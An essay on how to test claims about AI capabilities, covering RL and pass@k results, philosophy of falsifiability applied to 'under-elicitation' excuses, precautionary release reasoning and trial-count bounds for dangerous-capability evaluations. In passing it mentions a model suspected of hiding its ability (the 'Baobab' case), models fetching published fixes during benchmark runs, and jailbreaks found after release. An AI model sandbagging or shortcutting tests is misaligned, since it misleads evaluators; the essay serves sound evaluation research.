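*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before training than after.

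The researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 24 of the 25 problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME, five of six did, excluding one unclear case. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the result.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning. They also found that the original model was quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its success rate however many attempts it was given, which suggests that it had learned something new.

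Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it solves within many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate rises from 11% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost always have solved both before training and now solves only the first.

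A model can also begin to solve new problems while the total it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model began to solve some of these but stopped solving others that it had been able to solve before training. The paper concludes that the training does add reasoning ability, and that a lower overall score may result from too much training.

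Some of the new successes could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row (0.998²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.60), and it might succeed in the next 256 without further training. Running the original model a second time would show how many problems become "solvable" by chance alone.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests how reinforcement learning could produce a new ability from old ones. If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

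The researchers tested this with invented systems of symbols, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. They trained models only on single steps, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. Some Llama and Gemma models got worse at steps they had previously done well.

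Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on *k*, so people who agree on every success rate could still disagree about whether the training taught the model anything. With five steps at 30% each, the original model would have a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 91% chance within 1,000. By the paper's standard, a model with a success rate that low lacks the ability, but by the standard of pass@1,000, it probably had the ability before the training.

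The example also shows why training on single steps can work when training on the whole problem would not. In that experiment, the models made eight attempts at each training problem. At a 30% success rate, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight is right. At 0.24%, the chance is only 2%, so training would almost never have a success to reinforce.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this obstacle on ordinary mathematics problems. The usual method scores each attempt against the average for its group:

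advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + *ε*)

Here *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward and the average are zero, so the advantage is zero too and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues therefore ran three rounds in which they selected about 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning.

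On average, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered success within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points over the original models. On balance, this supports Yue and colleagues' view of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the new method includes worked solutions from a teacher. It also complicates the idea that a gain from very few examples must come from a hidden ability, since about 60 worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, were enough for the models to solve problems they previously could not. The models may already have been close to solving them, but then revealing an ability differs from teaching one only in degree.

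Looking inside the models has not settled the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. This result fits the view that training only makes existing reasoning more likely, but it covers only one kind of representation in one kind of task.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. If the model sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning mainly makes success more frequent. On tasks at the limit of its ability, training may produce new behaviour. If the model never produces a correct answer, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

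## When the explanation makes a capability claim untestable

Even training a model cannot end an argument about whether it has a hidden ability. If the model still fails after training, someone can say that the demonstrations were poor or that reinforcement learning never found a success to reward. Sometimes they will be right, but they can say something similar after the next failed attempt too. Such explanations may help people find out what a model can do, or they may only protect a belief from the evidence, depending on what the person offering them is prepared to predict.

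### The logic of an unlimited search

If a capability is the best score over a set *E* of elicitation methods, there are two opposite claims to make about a model *m*:

presence: *S*(*m*, *e*) ≥ *τ* for at least one method *e* in *E*

absence: *S*(*m*, *e*) < *τ* for every method *e* in *E*

One success proves the presence claim and refutes the absence claim. Failures are much weaker evidence, and if *E* has no limits, no number of them can settle either claim, because an untried method might still work.

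A writer who experimented with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, observed that sampling (having the model generate text) "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". There was good evidence for this. GPT-3 had at first done worse than chance on a benchmark about the meanings of words in context, and better prompts raised its score above 70%. OpenAI's researchers had also tested translation from French with a prompt containing ten examples, which worked worse than a prompt with none. The blog post *GPT-3* concludes that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". It is true that a failure doesn't prove the model lacks the ability, but a failure with a good prompt is still some evidence that it does.

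A METR researcher made the same point about safety tests, writing that elicitation efforts by default "only ever provide existence proofs". Evaluators can rarely show that nothing would work, because there are too many reasonable prompts to try. The researcher suggested giving evaluators an advantage over later users, such as fine-tuning or a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If evaluators fail even with that advantage, later users will probably fail too.

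The number of possible prompts is finite because models accept only a limited amount of text, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. The claims are testable only if *E* is a stated set that is small enough to test in full.

With 20 stated methods, evaluators can determine whether each claim is true, subject to sampling error. Suppose the best method works on 10% of attempts. An evaluator who doesn't know which method is best needs 29 runs of each, or 580 in all, for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If it works half the time, five runs of each are enough. Evaluators can also mistake luck for capability. If each of the 20 methods has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

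The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, gave an example with the same logic in *Conjectures and Refutations* (passage reproduced in the forum thread *Karl Popper*, Pelle, 2019). He imagines the claim that some sequence of Latin verses, spoken in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. One appearance would verify the claim, but no number of failed recitals could refute it, since there are always other verses to try. Popper was arguing against philosophers who counted a statement as meaningful if people could in principle verify it. By that standard, "unicorns exist" would be a scientific statement (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*).

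Popper added that such a claim is almost certain to be true in a large enough universe. The same holds for the claim that a model has a capability if any prompt is allowed, because some prompts contain the answer. Without limits on the methods, the presence claim is therefore close to trivial, and we learn almost nothing about the model from it.

Evidence can count against a capability claim even if logic alone can't refute it. A failed search for the ability is such evidence, provided that the person making the claim says beforehand how good the search is.

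### Rescuing a claim after it fails

Popper knew that people can save almost any theory if they want to. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he quotes the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." Popper lists four ways of doing this, and all of them have equivalents in arguments about AI:

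| How to save a theory | How it might sound in an argument about a model |
|---|---|
| Add a hypothesis for the purpose | "Something in the harness must have gone wrong" |
| Change a definition | "I never meant that kind of reasoning" |
| Doubt the experimenter | "The testers don't know how to prompt" |
| Doubt the theorist's ingenuity | "Somebody will find a way to bring it out" |

Popper proposed rules for these moves instead of banning them all, since each is sometimes justified. A new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole theory easier to refute. People may change a definition, but they must then examine the theory again as if it were new. Further experiments should settle doubts about the experimenter. People can ignore a bare appeal to what somebody might work out in the future.

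Popper's example of a bad rescue comes from physics. In the nineteenth century, physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Popper objected that this idea had no testable consequences and only restored the agreement between theory and experiment. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that it did have testable consequences, and Popper accepted the correction. He had mistaken an untested idea for an untestable one. Critics of elicitation claims can make the same mistake, so it helps if the person offering an explanation says how to test it.

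A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* offered an explanation that meets Popper's standard, because anyone with access to the model's settings could test it. People were sharing questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and some had run it with the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. At that setting the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeating the question gives the same wrong answer. According to the commenter, GPT-3 could get some such questions right nearly every time if the user raised the temperature, generated several answers and ranked them.

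Another forum debate had no such check. One participant argued that current models have many undiscovered abilities and that people consistently underestimate them. When a critic asked for examples, the participant listed general methods, including better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds. The critic said he wanted a concrete task that models fail now but could do with better elicitation. The first participant argued that the critic's failure to think of one meant little, because in three years people would know much more about using these models.

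His argument has some force, because people did learn to get more out of earlier models. That is a reason to expect some undiscovered abilities, but not any particular one. Nothing that happens within the three years could count against his claim. Another participant asked instead whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could, with maximum elicitation, match today's models. Evaluators can at least try every method known now if the old models are still available.

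### Judging a series of excuses

Popper's rule applies to one rescue at a time, but Imre Lakatos thought scientists should judge a whole series of changes to a theory. In his 1970 account, a change is *progressive* if it leads to a new prediction, and more so if the prediction comes true. A theory is *degenerating* if its supporters keep changing it only to catch up with results they did not expect.

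Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory of gravity in a similar way, by blaming a failed prediction on an unknown planet. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as the theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where a planet would have to be to explain this, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

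Le Verrier's two explanations had the same form, and both were testable. Nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which one was right. An appeal to poor elicitation should be tested too. It is reasonable to propose that a harness is keeping a model from showing an ability, and then to drop that explanation if changing the harness makes no difference.

Lakatos also imagined a scientist who won't give up a theory. A planet strays from its predicted path, so the scientist blames a second planet, too small for any existing telescope to see. When a larger telescope finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite sent to find the cloud finds nothing either, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. He tests each suggestion, but he never counts a failure against the theory.

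Evaluators could do the same with a model, blaming first the prompt, then the scaffold, then the token budget and finally the training. Each explanation might be sensible when they propose it. After four failures, though, they should conclude that the model probably lacks the ability, unless a fifth explanation is supported by evidence that the others lacked.

Lakatos's standard leaves it unclear when to abandon a theory. He accepted that a degenerating theory can recover, and his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard therefore never requires anyone to give one up. Someone defending a claim can address this in practice by choosing a stopping point before the tests begin. The choice may be somewhat arbitrary, but it prevents them from moving the stopping point after each failure.

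### What "other things being equal" can mean

People who blame poor elicitation often mean something like "this model can do two-hour programming tasks, other things being equal". The phrase "other things being equal" is the *ceteris paribus* condition from Meehl's scheme, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a claim with this condition has any content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* recounts that Lakatos raised the problem in 1970, when he noted that some theories rule out an event only if no other factor influences it.

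The encyclopedia illustrates the dilemma with examples such as "birds can fly". Without a qualification, the claim is false, because penguins and birds with broken wings can't fly. Listing exceptions doesn't help much, because there is always another one. But if the claim is that birds can fly unless something prevents them, it seems to mean only that birds fly except when they don't. Earman and Roberts (1999) give the example of a law that prices rise with demand if supply stays the same, and see little hope of a finite list of everything that could interfere.

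Some claims of this kind can still be tested. "Keeping the model's reasoning raises its score, other things being equal" compares two conditions, and an evaluator can test it by assigning runs to them at random. The evaluator doesn't need to list the other factors, because random assignment should make them about the same in both conditions. "The model would succeed if nothing interfered" is much harder to test, because it requires every source of interference to be absent.

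Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a solution for the harder kind in 1995. They compared the qualification to a cheque. Someone who uses it promises to explain every exception by some factor other than the law itself, and must have evidence for that factor besides the exception. If they can't do this, the cheque was worthless. So if a run fails and the evaluator blames a missing permission, they need evidence besides the failure, such as a system log showing that the permission was missing.

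This condition rules out many bad excuses, but Earman and Roberts found that some absurd claims still meet it, such as "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is independent evidence for that structure. The claim therefore meets the condition, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

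One could defend "other things being equal, pocket calculators can translate French" in the same way. Whenever a calculator fails to translate, its circuits explain the failure, and an engineer can examine them without mentioning French. But we have no reason to think the calculator would translate if the obstacle were removed, and replacing all its circuits would make it a different machine. So anyone who excuses a model's failure also needs to predict that the same model will succeed, or at least do better, once the obstacle is removed.

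Marc Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, defends vague qualifications such as "other things being equal" with an example. Jones says he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal, by which he means except on a muddy track, when he has hurt his leg, or something like that. He then fails on a good track in good health, and blames the race being held on the third Sunday in March. Nobody would accept this excuse, because the date is nothing like mud or an injury. In Lange's view, a vague qualification has content if people understand it well enough to argue about which factors count as exceptions without first checking whether the attempt succeeded.

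METR's list of spurious failures gives examples, such as a scaffold that cuts off part of the instructions, so evaluators can argue about whether a new problem is similar. Earman and Roberts worried that scientists could quietly change what counts as interference as new results arrive. Lange replies that people can also quietly reinterpret a claim that makes no exception for interference. He is right that wording alone cannot guarantee honesty, but when a developer has money at stake, a list written before the test at least makes changes easier to notice.

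"The model was under-elicited" can be useful shorthand for a testable claim, such as that the score will rise by 20 points if the harness stops discarding the model's reasoning. If the speaker has no such claim in mind, the word adds nothing to the fact that the model failed. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest that "ceteris paribus" plays a similar role in science, pointing to more respectable claims.

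### Four tests for an appeal to poor elicitation

These arguments suggest four requirements for anyone who blames poor elicitation for a failure:

1. **Name the factor.** "Bad elicitation" is too broad, because it covers anything from a refusal to a broken tool. The cause has to be specific enough for others to argue about, as mud is in Lange's example.
2. **Detect it apart from the failure.** This is Pietroski and Rey's condition. A log, a setting or a proof can provide the evidence.
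3. **Predict a new result.** Popper and Lakatos both ask for this, and it also excludes the pocket calculator. The best prediction is one that would probably be wrong if the explanation were wrong.
4. **Say what would count as losing.** Without this, the person can answer each failed prediction with a new excuse, like Lakatos's astronomer.

The table applies them to explanations of earlier results. The last column gives a result that the person offering each explanation could have agreed in advance would show they were wrong.

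| Explanation | Named? | Detectable apart from the failure? | New result | What would count as losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3: harness discards reasoning | Yes | Yes, in the harness | Score rose when it kept reasoning | No gain |
| River Crossing: no solution exists | Yes | Yes, by proof | Gemini solved most solvable versions | One valid solution |
| Hanoi, eight disks: output limit | Yes | Yes, by counting tokens | Wrong moves came long before the limit | This result |
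| Project Vend: too little scaffolding | Loosely | Partly | Profits rose, but the model changed too | Old model still loses money with new tools |
| o1: remaining failures mostly spurious | By type | Yes, in transcripts | Mostly untested | Runs still fail after a fix |
| Biology trial: novices asked poor questions | Yes | Yes, in conversations | Untested | Trained novices do no better |
| Baobab: model is hiding ability | Yes | No | Score rose, but so did a reference model's | Equal gains in models with nothing to hide |

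An explanation can meet all four requirements and still be wrong. The output limit was a good explanation for the failures with eight disks because it was precise enough for Apple's researchers to show that it did not fit them. But the explanation about Baobab predicted a gain from training that was almost as likely to appear if the explanation was false, because training can also raise the scores of models that are hiding nothing.

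An explanation that fails the tests can still be true. The novices may well have asked poor questions, and researchers could check this. Until they do, the explanation is a reason to run another experiment, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the models could have helped more.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have long used a similar distinction. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, their use of it. People forget, lose concentration and make slips, so their speech doesn't perfectly reflect what they know.

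Most people can't follow the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" when they hear it, even though it only uses an ordinary rule twice. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. Linguists usually say that listeners know the rule but run out of memory while applying it.

This explanation does well on the four tests. It attributes the difficulty to memory, which psychologists can measure without using sentences of this kind. It predicts that people will do better with time and a written copy, and that a sentence with one clause inside another will be much easier than one with two. If people with plenty of time and paper still could not work out the meaning, linguists would have reason to doubt that those people know the rule. The distinction would be empty if linguists blamed performance for every awkward sentence without looking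 for such evidence.

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, applied the distinction to machines in 2020, mainly to programs that recognise images. Some of these programs misidentify a picture after changes that a person can barely see, which suggests that they see very differently from people. Part of that difference may lie in human eyes, which cannot pick up such fine detail, rather than in what people know about objects. Firestone argued that comparisons should put people and machines under similar constraints, or adapt the task to suit each.

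Firestone had already tried this with Zhenglong Zhou in a 2019 study. Image programs sometimes give confident labels to pictures that look meaningless to people. The programs have to choose from a fixed list and can't answer that a picture is nonsense. When Zhou and Firestone also gave people a restricted choice and asked them to guess the machine's label, people guessed correctly at rates well above chance, so the labels made more sense to people than they first appeared to.

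Firestone's advice also applies to language models. If a person can use notes while playing a puzzle game but the model has to start afresh after every move, the comparison is unfair to the model. A model trained on thousands of published solutions, however, may have an unfair advantage.

A failure of performance can still matter. A listener's limited memory is part of the listener, and most people can't follow seven nested clauses by ear, however much they are encouraged. Similarly, a language model might have the competence to solve the Tower of Hanoi but be unable to write out 255 moves without an error. That competence doesn't help someone who needs the moves unless a scaffold or another aid can make up for the limit.

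### When people explain away every success

Claims that a model lacks an ability can become untestable too. A success should refute "this model cannot reason", but a sceptic can object that the model may have memorised the answer, that its training data may have contained the test questions (which researchers call *contamination*), or that it may have answered correctly without really understanding. If the sceptic can always find another reason to disqualify a success, no result can refute the claim.

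Such explanations are often correct, as they were for BERT's crude rules and for the models that downloaded published repairs in Liu and Han's early runs. In both cases, researchers named the cause and found evidence for it besides the high score.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tested one of GPT-3's successes in this way. Critics had complained that the model gave serious answers to nonsense questions. A user then found that GPT-3 would reply "Yo be real" to nonsense if the prompt told it to, which suggested that it could tell nonsense from sensible questions. Davis and others suspected that with this prompt it would also reject sensible questions. He added three examples to the prompt and the option of answering "I don't know", then reported every question he ran. As predicted, GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy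 ones.

Davis's test weakens the claim that GPT-3 could reliably recognise nonsense, but it can't show that no other prompt would have worked. Both sides learned something because both made predictions. The supporters correctly predicted that a better prompt would produce objections to nonsense, and the sceptics correctly predicted that it would also produce false alarms.

Memorisation can meet the four tests in much the same way. Evaluators can search the training data for the questions, if the developer gives access, or look for long passages copied from a known solution. If a model has mostly memorised the answers, it should do much worse on new questions of the same difficulty. Suppose it scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones. Memorisation might explain the ten-point difference, but the model still solved 80% of the new questions. A sceptic who attributes the whole score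 to memorisation would have to explain how. They might object that the new questions were too similar to the old ones, which is fair if they can say in advance how different the questions would have to be.

Claude Opus 5's success on SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered flawed remains unexplained. If memorised fixes account for most of its score, the model should do far worse on equally difficult bugs that programmers fixed after its training data ended. Until someone makes that comparison, a high score on an old public benchmark is weak evidence about whether those problems are flawed.

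The third excuse, that a model doesn't really understand, is harder to test. When GPT-3 was the leading model, the forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that later models would get better at abstract reasoning only in the sense that it would be easier to get text that "sounds like" reasoning, and that little would come of this. The second claim can be tested, and it has held up poorly, since later models repair complex software and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. None of these successes can refute the first claim, because a sceptic can say that even a correct solution only sounds like reasoning.

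Some philosophers use "understanding" to mean something that no test of performance could reveal. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding a word. He may be right, but his argument does not imply that the program will fail at any task. Someone who says that a model cannot do a job because it lacks understanding needs a different argument, and has to specify where that lack will show up in the model's work.

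Sceptics may also respond to a success by changing their definition of reasoning. The success may reveal that the old definition was too easy to satisfy, as happened with tests that crude heuristics could pass. But Popper's rule, which is fair, requires the sceptic to state the new definition before the next test and accept that the model met the old one.

### Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out

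The best defence of blaming a model's failure on poor elicitation, without testing that explanation, is that it need not involve claiming that the model has the ability. When a developer is deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, missing a dangerous ability could be disastrous. Being unable to rule out the ability may be a good reason to take precautions, even if the evaluators think the model probably lacks it.

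A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the expected loss if it does and the developer takes no precautions, and *C* the cost of precautions that would prevent that loss. The precautions are worth taking if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

If the loss would be $1 billion and the precautions cost $1 million, the precautions are worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. A developer could be 99% sure that the model is harmless and still be right to pay for them.

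There is also evidence that testers miss things. Developers usually search hard for *jailbreaks* (prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse) before releasing a model, yet users have found working ones within hours or days of almost every recent release. Users have far more time and people than any evaluator, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. An evaluator who demanded proof of each missed ability would learn about some of them too late.

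This is a strong argument for adding a safety margin, but not for believing that the model has the ability. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. If a developer's report says that evaluators could not rule out an ability, that is a reason for caution, but people who repeat it as a finding that the model has the ability are making a claim without evidence.

The calculation also needs a value for *p*. Nobody can strictly rule out that some prompt would make even a very weak model dangerous, but that is compatible with a probability of one in a billion. At that probability, the precautions in the example would cost a million times more than the expected loss they would prevent. Someone who thinks the probability is above 0.1% has to give reasons, and failed attempts to elicit more from the model then count as evidence against that estimate. METR's finding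 that specialised scaffolds did not clearly beat its own is one such result, at least for the models and tasks it covered.

Without some such limit, the argument would bar every model. Even an unlimited search can't rule out dangerous abilities in any model, weak or strong, so a developer who required that before release would never release anything. It would also have to withdraw the models people already use, however long they had used them without harm.

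The same reasoning applies when the danger is trusting a model too much. A hospital choosing a model to check prescriptions can reasonably keep a pharmacist checking the results because the model's high test score might come from memorisation. The hospital doesn't have to believe that the model is incompetent. But if it would keep the pharmacist however well the model did on new cases, then possible memorisation is no longer its reason for doing so.

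## Capability claims that a test can count against

Evaluators can avoid many arguments about a failed test by writing down beforehand what a failure will mean. METR did part of this in its 2024 guidelines by listing the kinds of failure an evaluator may excuse. The four tests for an appeal to poor elicitation also work best before anyone has seen a result, when nobody knows which side an answer will help.

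### Settling the method first

UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for staff across its research on risks such as cyberattacks and criminal misuse. In roughly the order in which an evaluator would need them, the steps are:

1. Choose a suitable baseline, so that it is clear how much later changes help.
2. Decide what type of analysis to use.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Fix egregious failures, make sure the model has the right tools, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help.
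5. Keep test questions out of the tuning data, and allow for differences between the two.
6. Report negative results as well as positive ones, in a standard format.

Choosing the analysis early stops evaluators from picking whichever comparison looks best afterwards. Recording negative results lets them show which other prompts they tried if someone later blames the prompt. But step 4 has no clear end, since there is always another prompt to try, so two careful teams could follow the checklist and stop at different scores. The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats the more creative parts of the checklist as norms that are still developing.

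The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives numbers for step 5. It recommends exploring by hand on two to five questions, tuning prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions, and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score. As in METR's procedure, evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning.

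This split makes it harder to show that a model lacks an ability. On a benchmark of 100 questions, it leaves only 20 to 30 for the final test, too few to show that a success rate is very low. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

The network also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a company that hosts a model may run a degraded version of it, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. An evaluator who finds this out before the main test won't have to consider it later as an explanation for a low score.

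A stricter practice is *preregistration*, in which researchers commit to their objectives and methods before collecting data. In the network's version, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model. Writing the report first forces them to decide what they would conclude from a failure. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration matters most in behavioural experiments, where researchers write prompts for the experiment and have no held-out test set. *PREP-Eval* gives a step-by-step guide and notes that there is no generally established protocol for AI evaluations outside the leading developers' practices.

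Preregistration lets readers see when researchers change their plan, though it does not guarantee that the plan is good or that researchers will follow it. For instance, Starace had published a plan for the GAIA experiment, so readers could see that switching off the models' reasoning was a change and take it into account.

### Stating the assumptions

A plan for the test still leaves the step from the result to a conclusion about danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to publish and defend the assumptions behind that step. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They identify three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model is safe because it failed a set of tests, and judge separately whether anyone could defend them for misuse by people and for harm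 by an AI acting on its own:

| Assumption | Misuse by people | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | Perhaps, with help from experts | Much harder, because an AI may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous task | Perhaps, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how |
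| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps, if they have more access than users | Unclear how at present |

The assumption about test tasks is stronger than it may look, because it requires success on the test to be *necessary* for success at the real task. Suppose evaluators judge whether a model could break into a company's network by testing whether it can find flaws in the company's software. A model that fails the test might still get in by tricking an employee into giving away a password. Better elicitation on the software test would not reveal that ability.

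Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous, by looking for milder abilities that should appear first. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind these predictions. Three are versions of those in the table. The others are that the dangerous ability cannot develop without the milder one, that the gap between them is wide enough to notice, that evaluators track everything that improves models, and that their forecasts are accurate. They consider the tracking feasible if developers report honestly, but think nobody can yet rigorously justify the assumptions about the order of abilities or the gap. If the dangerous ability appears at 1.5 times the computation at which the milder one appears, a developer who tests only when computation has doubled could miss the warning.

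Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review the published assumptions, and that development of high-risk systems stop unless the experts judge them very likely to hold. They say several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so the rule could stop a project even if its model failed every test for dangerous capabilities. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on what would be lost by stopping. They also propose, more modestly, that a developer who cannot defend the assumptions should claim nothing about the model beyond its results on the specific tests, which is useful whether or not the stopping rule is reasonable.

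A follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), says that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on what a model can do. That is true when the search is unlimited, but if evaluators state the methods and tasks and run enough trials, they can put an upper limit on the success rate for those methods and tasks.

### What it takes to show a low success rate

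As with pass@*k*, a model with a success rate of *p* fails all of *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 100 trials without a success, the upper bound is 2.95%. After only ten, it is 26%, so a model that fails ten attempts at a simulated attack might still succeed about a quarter of the time. The table shows how many trials it takes to put the bound below a given rate, depending on how many successes the evaluator is prepared to allow:

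| Rate to rule out | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 trials | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 trials | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 trials | 473 | 628 |

The evaluator has to choose the column before starting the test. Otherwise, they could plan 299 trials, see one success and extend the test to 473, which would give the model a second chance to pass and make a wrong conclusion more likely.

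A model whose true success rate is below the 1% limit may still succeed at least once in 299 trials. The chance of no successes is only 22% if the true rate is 0.5%, and 74% if it is 0.1%. A single success therefore means that the test failed to rule out a rate above 1%, but it doesn't show that the rate is that high.

The limit also has to suit the danger. An attacker who can try 100 times needs only a small chance of success on each try. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, evaluators need 5,841 trials without a success.

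These figures assume that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. Suppose a model always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the rest. If it runs each of 30 tasks ten times, the chance that all 300 runs fail is 21%, the same as if it ran each task once (0.95³⁰). Repeating a task gives more information about that task but little about others. NIST has published a method, based on generalised linear mixed models, that can often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques. It illustrates the method with 22 leading models on three benchmarks.

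In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this question as a test of whether a model's success rate is below a safety threshold. They report that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. They also say that checking the evidence after each trial can reduce the average number of trials needed by up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

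Stopping as soon as the results are clear enough saves trials. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. After each trial, the evaluator calculates how many times as likely the results so far are at the lower rate as at the higher one. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluator stops when the ratio reaches 20 or falls to 1/20. Without any successes, this takes 332 trials. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average is about 420 trials, compared with 628 for a fixed test that allows two successes and is about as likely to reach the right answer.

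Testing for several dangers at once requires more trials for each, because every test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten dangers and an overall error rate of 5%, each test is allowed 0.5%, and showing that a model's success rate is below 1% takes 528 trials without a success instead of 299.

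All of these bounds apply only to the protocol the evaluator used. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 30 pencil puzzles that it answered directly, without extended reasoning, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on its success rate, but it solved 30% of them when it could work in stages. The bound still holds for direct answers. Running 3,000 direct attempts would have lowered it further without revealing that the model could do better by working in stages.

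The same arithmetic lets a test count against a claim that a model *has* an ability. Suppose a developer claims that its model can solve at least half of a certain kind of task in a named scaffold. If the model solves 41 or fewer of 100 new tasks, that is evidence against the claim, since a model with a true rate of 50% would do that badly less than 5% of the time. Because the developer chose the scaffold in advance, it can't easily blame the scaffold afterwards.

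### Claims that no finite test can support

A claim that a model never fails, or that no prompt will ever make it succeed, is much harder to test than a claim that its average success rate is low. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. It assumes that the evaluator knows the full range of tasks, that the model stays the same throughout, and that the evaluator sees only the scores, not the inside of the model.

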